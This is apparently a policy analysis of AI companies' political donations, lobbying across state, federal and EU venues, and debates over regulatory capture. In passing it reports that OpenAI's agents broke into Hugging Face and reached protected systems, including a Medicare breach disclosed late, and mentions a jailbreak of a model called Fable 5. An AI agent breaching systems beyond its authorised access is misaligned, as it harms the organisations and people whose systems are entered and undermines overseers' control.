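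NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on Graham at more than $4.1 million. Stan gives $4.8 million, as do Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and Citation Needed's count had reached $5.2 million by 22 November. The figure may have grown because some spending was reported late, and some counts may leave out part of what the two committees spent.

Carson, who leads the rival network, said after the vote that Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". The race is poor evidence for such a general claim. Leading the Future spent its money in the final weeks, when Graham already looked vulnerable, so it probably spent the money because she was in a weak position. Republicans also lost Senate seats in several other states, amid anger over living costs and the war in Iran.

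However, data centres seem to have been a real liability for candidates. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same night. The industry's money could pay for more advertisements, but it also gave Andrews something to attack.

### When is an executive's donation the company's act?

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and the FEC filing supports this by listing them as the donors. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quotes a 2025 post in which Brockman wrote that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation".

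Critics question whether Brockman should be treated as fully separate from OpenAI. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" while funding a super PAC against its supporters. Brockman, a Leading the Future donor, met officials as OpenAI's representative when he signed the White House Accord in September. OpenAI would also benefit if Congress passed the lighter rules he was paying to promote.

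The trackers differ in how they treat donations by individuals. Citation Needed groups the Brockmans' $25 million under a related AI company. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* warns on its page for Andreessen Horowitz that individual donations come from employees and may not reflect the company's views. That warning doesn't fit the firm's first $25 million very well. The filing shows that the firm's management company paid the money, and it attributes half to each founder. Because the founders own and run the firm, the distinction between their donations and the firm's hardly matters here.

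Brockman made his political donation with personal money, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's board or policy staff had any part in the decision. Many employees openly opposed it. The donation is therefore probably best described as a senior executive's private political decision rather than company policy. Its consequences for OpenAI were foreseeable, however, and he withdrew the second half because the company had to deal with the damage.

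By the same standard, Amodei's $1 million was also personal, and anyone who attributes Brockman's gift to OpenAI should attribute Amodei's to Anthropic. Amodei gave much less than Brockman, but his gift was closer to company policy because Anthropic had already given $20 million to the same network for the same goals.

Anthropic's $40 million undisputedly came from the company, but whether it was election spending is disputed. When Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million in February, it mentioned no limit on how Public First Action could use the money. A Bloomberg Government headline the same day, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), presented it as money for campaigns. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that the money was restricted. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could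 be used to influence the election of any candidate.

Because of the restriction, it is wrong to say that Anthropic paid for the Bores advertisements. But the restriction may not have reduced election spending at all, because a nonprofit that can cover its policy work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. By the end of June, those other donors had given Public First Action about $60 million, far more than the $15.4 million it had given Jobs and Democracy PAC by the end of September.

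Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action because Anthropic was its only publicly known donor. Its other donors could include Anthropic's founders or staff, or people with no connection to the company. The network won't name them, which is awkward because it campaigns for transparency from AI developers.

### The administration and the new Congress

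Brockman's $25 million donation to MAGA Inc. was one of the largest that Trump's super PAC received in the second half of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* suggests that donors like him may hope for access to the administration. OpenAI already had plenty of access before Brockman's donation, as Altman had announced Stargate beside Trump in January 2025. After the donation, the administration still asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 launch in June 2026.

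Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026, 15 days before Trump told agencies to drop the company's products. The gift could have added to officials' hostility, since it paid for a campaign against the administration's policy on state AI laws. But the dispute over the Pentagon contract had begun months earlier and can explain the ban on its own. Anthropic made a second gift in July, and Lutnick still said in September that he trusted the company.

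The money may have done more harm to the industry's relations with Congress, where Democrats won control of the House. Miller and colleagues report that Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said the new majority had to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and that Senator Ed Markey promised a flood of subpoenas. They may not follow through, but two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, which gives members a reason to keep some distance from industry donors.

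Leading the Future still helped 41 candidates who won, and it needs less from them than Public First needs from its allies. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore block a strict bill with 41 senators, while supporters need those 60 votes, a House majority and usually the president's signature. But Ben McAdams of Utah, who received about $1.1 million in support from the network, called for "federal guardrails" after his victory.

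The winning candidates Public First backed include Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and plans to spend again in 2028. Its only named Democratic donor, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again, and he started a separate effort to repair Silicon Valley's relations with Democrats.

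## Whether a company's tracks agree with one another

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave money to a network that wants light AI rules, and in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory ones. Critics often call this kind of mismatch hypocrisy, a word that covers several different situations, some of them harmless.

### Contradiction, emphasis and spillover

A company contradicts itself when it asks one government body for something it opposes before another. Both requests must concern the same rule, come from people who speak for the company, and be close enough in time that a change of mind can't explain the difference. For example, a developer would contradict itself if it told a Senate committee that companies should have to report safety incidents and, in the same month, asked the Commerce Department to keep reporting voluntary.

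If the developer instead talks to the committee about safety tests and to the Commerce Department about foreign sales, its messages differ in emphasis. Both can be true, but an official who hears only one may be misled about what the company wants.

Spillover occurs when a company's act on one track changes its relations on another. This can happen even if the company told everyone the same thing, as when a Commerce official dislikes its testimony and delays its export licence. A company that contradicts itself in private may suffer no spillover if nobody finds out.

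A company that says only that it supports regulation can oppose almost any bill without contradicting itself. A fair test therefore has to compare specific requests, such as those in letters, formal submissions and positions on bills.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed that Congress create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems and revoke licences when needed. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents on what the company had asked for in Brussels while the EU was writing its AI Act. The act puts strict duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk".

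Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI asked the EU to:

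- drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, and rely on labelling instead;
- exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check;
- let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the act left out the amendment and created a separate category for "foundation models" with fewer duties, which OpenAI supported. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to reduce the act's burden on large AI providers, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result.

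These documents don't prove that OpenAI contradicted itself, because a company can want licences for a few very powerful models and still object to treating every general-purpose model as high risk. There was little difference between these two groups of models in 2022, when GPT-3 was one of the most capable available, but OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the eight months between the white paper and Altman's testimony. The company told Perrigo that it had commented on the draft at policymakers' request and had since spoken publicly about AI's advancing capabilities. OpenAI seems mostly to have varied its emphasis, expressing general support for regulation in public and objecting to particular clauses when it dealt with officials.

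Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now made the better criticism that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused when someone proposed making them a legal minimum. The white paper partly supports him, because it describes the company's safeguards at length and seems to suggest that they should keep its models out of the high-risk class.

Perrigo obtained the papers through freedom of information requests to the Commission. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so a similar paper sent to a senator might never become public. The record has gaps even in Europe. It includes a March 2023 meeting at which OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features, but readers can infer little from a demonstration about what the company wanted from the law by then.

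The European Commission later considered softening the AI Act after complaints from large technology companies and the US government, according to a Financial Times report cited in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI had by then signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI, but that public commitment does not show what the company wanted from the revision.

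### OpenAI and state laws

In March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed to the White House that companies work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", including by testing their models at federal sites. In return, they would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Cooperation would also make it easier to win government contracts. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

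OpenAI was deliberately tying its tracks together, so that good relations with federal testers would protect a company from state regulators. It tried something similar in California that August. It asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the EU code, both of which OpenAI had done (OpenAI, 2025).

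In late September, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson then welcomed the law as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", provided the state implemented it correctly.

By 2026 OpenAI was treating state laws as a route to a national one. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework built on what the states' frontier safety laws had in common. In July, Lehane (2026) called this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under this approach, states would pass matching laws until they had created a national standard in practice, but they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California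 to add rules to SB 53.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

OpenAI's position went from "purely voluntary" to "mandatory" in 18 months, a change the company has openly acknowledged in part. Its motives are less certain. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, an AFP story, connects the timing with growing public fear after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also reports that critics close to the White House complain that mandatory rules would protect the largest companies by raising costs for smaller ones. OpenAI replies that the rules should apply only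 to the handful of companies at the frontier.

The change may also be smaller than it looks. A mandatory federal law can override stricter state laws, so OpenAI could ask for binding rules in 2026 and still want the preemption it wanted in 2025. In his September post, Lehane neither asks for preemption nor rules it out. He says states should keep acting until Congress does, and that Congress can then turn their common safeguards into federal law. OpenAI's lobbyists' conversations with congressional staff about stricter state provisions would settle the question, but they are private.

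OpenAI's conduct was harder to reconcile with its advocacy. The same post says developers should have to give "prompt written notice" when their models get past another organisation's security and reach protected systems, and that OpenAI had advocated this in California. Yet OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until the day after the post. The Australian government had waited weeks for an email, so it had good reason to doubt the company's commitment to prompt notice. OpenAI's conduct is not a contradiction in the sense used here, because the company did not ask two governments for opposite things.

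### Google and the state "patchwork"

Google also asked the White House in March 2025 for federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget. Just Security lists preemption among the main themes of the submissions to the White House, alongside energy and export controls.

Google told American officials about the cost of many state laws, and at the G20 meeting in September 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight. These messages differ in emphasis, but asking for fewer state rules and more coordination between countries is consistent, since a company that sells everywhere would benefit from one set of rules.

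Google's earlier position in Europe is harder to reconcile with this. Perrigo reports that Google and Microsoft wanted the AI Act's strictest duties to fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, rather than those that build general-purpose models. International oversight of frontier AI would presumably place duties on the builders. But Google lobbied in Europe at least three years before Hassabis spoke, and models had become far more capable by then. Google would be contradicting itself if it were now privately opposing duties on developers while Hassabis publicly supports them, but no public document shows that it is.

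### Brockman's donations

Leading the Future, the network Brockman funded, spent millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Lehane's September post lists the RAISE Act among the state laws OpenAI has supported. If OpenAI had paid for the advertisements against him, it would have been attacking a legislator for writing a law it supports.

Brockman's gift was probably a private decision. If so, it does not count as a contradiction, because only one of the two positions is the company's. OpenAI and Leading the Future also both want a national framework, though they disagree on how strict it should be and on what the states should do until it exists.

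The donation could still lead a state legislator who saw what happened to Bores to trust OpenAI's endorsement of a safety bill less, regardless of whose money it was. The known effects were among OpenAI's own staff. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's policy staff ever asked the network to leave supporters of the RAISE Act alone.

### Anthropic and the bar on state laws

In spring 2025, Congress was considering the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main legislative package, which included a provision that would effectively have barred states from regulating AI. OpenAI and Google pushed for the provision, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic opposed it because it thought waiting for Congress to regulate AI was too risky for the country. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*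 (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. In July the Senate advanced the package without the provision.

That same month Anthropic won its Pentagon award, and in August it offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. Selling software to the government is consistent with opposing a bill the president wants, because the government can buy Claude whether or not states are allowed to regulate AI.

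The company emphasised different things to different audiences. Its sales pitch was about speed and competition with China, while its policy argument was about risk. But officials heard both at its Futures Forum that September. FedScoop reported that Amodei said the country had to beat China but "not destroy ourselves in the process", and that he argued the transparency rule he wanted would not hamper innovation. An audience that hears both arguments is less likely to be misled by the emphasis on one.

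Anthropic and OpenAI were closer on state laws than their fight over the provision suggests. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September and said in the same statement that it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations". Until Congress acted, however, OpenAI wanted relief from state rules, while Anthropic wanted states to go ahead. A year later Lehane wrote that states should "fill the vacuum" in the meantime, which is roughly what Anthropic had argued.

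### The White House's anger

Albergotti, relying on unnamed sources, writes that Anthropic's lobbying against the provision angered White House staff working on AI, who had come to see the company as an obstacle. At a White House meeting, officials complained about the lobbying and about Anthropic's hiring of former Biden administration officials, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. They were also annoyed by Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Anthropic declined to comment.

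Ben Buchanan, another former Biden official, was advising Anthropic. According to one of Albergotti's sources, Buchanan had opposed the administration's plan to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was more cautious in public, saying the United States should build an AI platform around the world but comparing the computers to factories that could make both cars and tanks and would need very good security. Buchanan's objections are not automatically Anthropic's, just as Brockman's donations may not reflect OpenAI's policy, but officials seem to have held the objections against Anthropic anyway.

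Anthropic considered changing course on hiring in June 2025, when, The Information reports, it was close to choosing a Republican for its top government relations job. After more internal discussion, it called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. The reasons are not public, so the decision could equally have been a judgement about the candidate or a refusal to please the White House.

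In 2025 the spillover seems to have affected mostly officials' attitudes. Officials were angry in May, but the Pentagon award and the $1 offer still went ahead that summer. Different people ran those purchases, and they may not have known or cared what White House staff thought about state laws. The anger may have made officials less forgiving when the Pentagon dispute came in 2026, but that dispute arose separately, from the contract terms.

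### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

The friction became public in October 2025. Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and arguing that people had to master their fears before they could understand and tame it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company the main cause of a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to the Washington Examiner.

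Sacks thought Anthropic wanted the regulation it asked for, but for selfish reasons. The company was asking for regulation in both its public statements and its lobbying, so he was not accusing it of inconsistency. Comparing its tracks can't settle whether he was right about its motive, because a company seeking an advantage and a company worried about safety could send the same letters.

His claim about the states is easier to check, and it looks exaggerated. Albergotti counts 600 state AI bills in 2024, about 100 of which became law. Anthropic was still a small presence in lobbying then, so many of those bills must have come from legislators with concerns of their own. Anthropic did help keep the states free to legislate, but that is a much smaller role than being principally responsible for what they proposed.

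Sacks also accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". But according to the Washington Examiner, the company had paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two firms founded by Republican lobbyists, and about a quarter as much to Tower 19, a firm aligned with Democrats. Mary Croghan, one of Anthropic's in-house lobbyists, had been a senior Republican staffer on the judiciary committee. Anthropic was sending each party lobbyists that party was likely to listen to. It is unknown whether they all made the same requests.

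Amodei answered Sacks with a blog post about Anthropic's cooperation with the administration, using the company's friendlier tracks to defend it on a hostile one. The post is reasonable evidence that Anthropic did not oppose the administration in general. It is a weaker answer to Sacks, who had already complained that Anthropic presented itself as a target while working with the government. A company could cooperate on contracts and tests with either motive for wanting regulation.

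### Two California laws that both companies backed

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, the day of Lehane's post. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports, citing Politico, that Anthropic had endorsed both bills by August. It also reports that OpenAI announced its support in the hours before the signing. By then the legislature had already passed the bills, so OpenAI's endorsement could not have changed their text.

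SB 813 directs a state agency to take steps by 2028 to select and regulate private organisations that can assess the risks of AI systems. Legislators removed a proposed safety commission before passing the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, though Gizmodo describes the commission as new. The system is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. SB 813 does not itself require a developer to hire an auditor, so the companies gave up little by endorsing it.

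OpenAI supported California's SB 813, although Lehane's view in July was that states should leave technical reviews to federal experts. In September he said that OpenAI still preferred federal assessment but that California could help to establish the rules until Congress acted. The apparent conflict is also smaller because the law has private organisations do the assessments, though state officials will need some technical knowledge to decide which organisations are competent.

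It is unclear whether OpenAI worked against these bills before it backed them. AFP says the company had lobbied against some of the four California bills but doesn't say which ones. OpenAI's statement that it did not endorse some of them could mean that it opposed them or that it stayed silent. A committee analysis from April 2025, reproduced by CalMatters, lists neither OpenAI nor Anthropic among the supporters or opponents of SB 813. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's position because the bill was revised many times afterward.

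SB 813 changed so much between versions that a company could honestly have opposed the 2025 bill and supported the 2026 law, or the reverse. The early version would have made the developer of a certified model nearly immune from lawsuits over injuries the model caused. Consumer groups objected, and the bill's author first weakened the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final law has no such protection.

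The April 2025 opponents also included TechNet and Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups. Companies can use such groups to fight a bill without signing the letter themselves. A company that endorsed a bill while asking its trade group to fight it would be contradicting itself. But trade groups can also take positions that some of their members dislike, so showing a contradiction would require knowing what the company had told the group.

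## Access, influence and capture: does this engagement change policy?

Whether a company is consistent across its tracks does not determine whether it gets the policy it wants. Critics of the AI industry believe that the tracks together have shifted policy in the companies' favour, which they call regulatory capture. In 2025 David Sacks used the same phrase for nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was using fear to get regulation that hurt start-ups.

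### Telling capture from agreement

Regulatory capture occurs when policy persistently favours the interests of the regulated industry over the public interest. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for it: a policy outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have caused that outcome. Neither a harmful policy that officials chose by themselves nor a useful rule that a company asked for is therefore capture.

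Some scholars define capture more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who counts any influence of special interests on what the state does as capture. That definition covers almost every successful lobbying campaign, including one that makes the public better off, so the narrower definition is more useful for deciding whether something has gone wrong.

Suppose the Commerce Department drafts a rule requiring developers to report every safety incident within a day. A company's policy chief visits the deputy secretary, and a month later the department drops the rule. The visit alone shows access. If the department had already decided to drop the rule because it had nobody to read the reports, the company and the department just happened to agree. If the visit changed the decision, the company had influence, and the public may have gained, for example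 if the policy chief showed that a one-day limit would produce thousands of useless reports. It would be capture only if the change made the public worse off and the department went on deciding such questions in the industry's favour. An outsider would see the same meeting and withdrawn rule in each case.

Agreement is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture.

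The public interest is also hard to define. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about safety could disagree about whether a weak rule shows industry capture.

Sacks's version of the complaint goes back to George Stigler's 1971 model, in which established firms want strict regulation, such as licensing, because it keeps newcomers out. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed companies using AI policy this way, and one of them thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none.

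### The critics' argument

The critics' case has four steps:

1. Officials depend on AI companies for their knowledge of frontier models.
2. The companies select what they tell officials, and the selection favours the companies.
3. Several tracks let a company repeat its account in every venue that could decide a question.
4. Policy therefore drifts away from the public interest.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, call the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law. *Law Proofing the Future* explains why AI might be especially prone to capture: innovation is fast, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI clearly meets all three conditions, but they only make capture easier and don't show that it has happened.

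### What officials can find out for themselves

Until a developer shares the information, nobody else knows how it trained a model or what the model did in internal tests. Companies managing information to their advantage came up in nine of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Officials can check what a developer shows them much better than they can discover what it has left out. They have their own testers at CAISI and the NSA, who rejected some of Anthropic's fixes for the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. But CAISI tests models only because developers agree to it, and the government learnt of that jailbreak from another company, Amazon.

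Congress is in a weaker position than the Commerce Department because it has no testers of its own. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics: "it feels like you're just losing."

Officials can also consult academics, though many of these have ties to the industry too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that most computer science faculty have worked for a big technology company or received money from one. Influence over academia came up in ten of the 17 interviews. Funding doesn't make a researcher's findings wrong, and one interviewee thought companies mostly support academics who already share their views. But that support could still mean that officials hear more from those academics than from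 others.

### What companies choose to tell them

Trade group estimates are a simple example of selection. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. A legislator who hears only the total would probably think it meant lower spending.

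*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a subtler form, in which every statement may be true. Companies present safety evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has reached a dangerous level, so voluntary commitments tied to those tests look sufficient. They also describe the science of evaluation as young, which makes binding rules look premature. In 2024 Amodei called its immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research is then the natural next step, and the participation of government institutes and academics in that research makes the voluntary system look more credible.

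The two claims are compatible, because a test can be good enough for a company's own decisions and still too unsettled to write into a statute. Yew and Judge accept that safety techniques may work as advertised. They offer a way to interpret these techniques, with examples, but do not measure whether the techniques have weakened any law. In their clearest example of an outcome, Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final act has a limited exemption. Many independent developers also wanted an exemption, so Google's request may not have been decisive.

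Events since then only partly fit Yew and Judge's account. As they would expect, Trump's June 2026 testing framework and the White House Accord are both voluntary. But Anthropic endorsed a binding California law in 2025, and OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules in 2026.

Rival companies also correct one another. Anthropic and Nvidia give officials opposite advice on selling chips to China, and Amazon reported a flaw in a model whose developer it partly owns. An official who hears both sides is harder to mislead. Officials lose this protection when the companies agree, as they largely do about wanting more electricity for data centres. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence" because governments often defer to it.

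Cutting off contact between companies and government would be worse. Australia, for example, might never have learnt of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable for this reason. They recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, and stronger transparency rules.

### Evidence from interviews and public comments

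In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
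| Advocacy, including private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academia | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Executives' status and perceived expertise | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The ranking is useful because so much of this activity leaves no public record. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, so a company can succeed at it without asking for a specific decision. But the numbers count experts' opinions about what matters, not how far any channel changed policy. Donations might rank higher today, since the interviews took place before the AI industry's super PACs existed.

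Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments submitted to ten federal agencies on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, then used language models to find the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical studies, their comments should cite more evidence than other people's.

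At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. University commenters cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, only ten were businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

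This weakens one version of the second step in the critics' argument, but only for public comments. A developer describing its own unreleased model has nothing to cite, so a comment with few sources can still contain facts that officials cannot get elsewhere. A company that wants to mislead an agency would also probably avoid doing so in a public document that its rivals can read. The study does not measure effects on policy, because many of the proposals have not yet led to rules.

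Tran and colleagues cite research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But they also cite a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a comment, they made no related change to the binding text, and they often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. Love thinks agencies do this to protect their rules in court. A company whose comment is quoted in a final rule therefore can't assume that the comment had any influence.

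### What access is worth

Three well-known studies of lobbying in general help with the third step, the claim that companies gain from being present in many venues.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them. A member of Congress has limited staff time to divide among issues such as AI and farming. If a lobbyist supplies draft text, research and information about other members' votes on AI, each hour spent on AI achieves more, so a sympathetic member does more on the subject. An opponent has no use for the help. On this theory, lobbying can change policy without changing any legislator's opinion.

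The theory fits AI policy in Congress well, because technical help is scarce there and a small office could hardly write a frontier AI bill alone. It also suggests that critics overemphasize repetition, since a company present in five venues may gain most from having an ally in each for whom it can do useful work. The theory fits the executive branch less well. Lutnick was not a natural ally of Anthropic when he imposed the export controls in June, and the company had to change its product before he lifted them.

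In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen measured the value of personal connections by following lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent when that senator left office. The fall was immediate, and larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. The lobbyists' knowledge of policy did not change when the senator left, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

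This probably applies to the outside firms that AI companies hire, such as Ballard Partners, whose value to Anthropic would presumably fall if Susie Wiles left the White House. But revenue shows what clients will pay for access, and they can overestimate what it gets them. Connections may also matter less to a frontier developer than to most companies, because officials want to hear about its models whoever makes the introduction.

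In *All the President's Friends* (2020), Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang matched White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 with share prices. They found that the shares of companies whose executives met senior officials did a little under 1 per cent better than expected in the weeks around the meeting. Those companies also seemed to receive more government contracts and more regulatory relief. After Trump won in 2016, the shares of companies with access to the Obama administration did worse than those of similar companies.

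This comes closest of the three to showing that access changes decisions, but executives do not visit the White House at random. Officials may invite a company because they already plan to buy from it. The method would also have been little use for studying the leading AI start-ups, because OpenAI was privately held throughout 2025 and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026. Access may also be less dependable than it was under Obama, since Anthropic went from being banned across the government to appearing on stage at a cabinet secretary's event in about six months.

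### Whether policy has drifted

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think the industry had already captured US AI policy, but many were concerned about its influence. The interviews took place in early 2024, when there was little AI policy to capture. The federal government has since promoted data centres and AI exports and tried to remove state rules, which is roughly what much of the industry wanted.

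Officials may have wanted these things anyway. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri argues that many policymakers believe in the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the idea that a country must dismantle safety oversight to win the AI race. An official who believes this could oppose a strict rule without being lobbied. But it is hard to separate officials' own convictions from company influence, because companies promote the same belief. Experts told Wei and colleagues that corporate representatives regularly warn policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI arms race with China.

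Nvidia provides a stronger case for influence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang lobbied for months and built a close relationship with Trump before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. About 225,000 were for Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

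Nvidia had access, made a specific request and got the decision it wanted, and the risk to the public is easy to see. But Trump might have made the same decision without Huang, because he had already ordered the government to promote AI exports. The shift in Nvidia's favour also may not last. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and leaders of both parties in the House supported putting new chip limits into the annual defence bill. Nvidia seems likely to have influenced policy, but whether that amounts to capture depends on what happens to those limits.

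### The government's stronger hand

Some of the evidence instead suggests that the companies are the weaker party. Officials have powers that companies cannot match: they can cancel a contract, stop a company from selling its product or demand its documents. In June 2026, the government shut off Anthropic's newest models within hours, in a quarter when the company spent more on lobbying than ever before. OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, limited its next launch at officials' request.

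The White House Accord did not protect its signatories from investigation either. OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September, and the next day news came out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating both for possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connects the probe with scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

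Axios reported on 15 October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and a spokesperson confirmed it, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC is seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the commission reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives and later send demands to other AI companies. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws.

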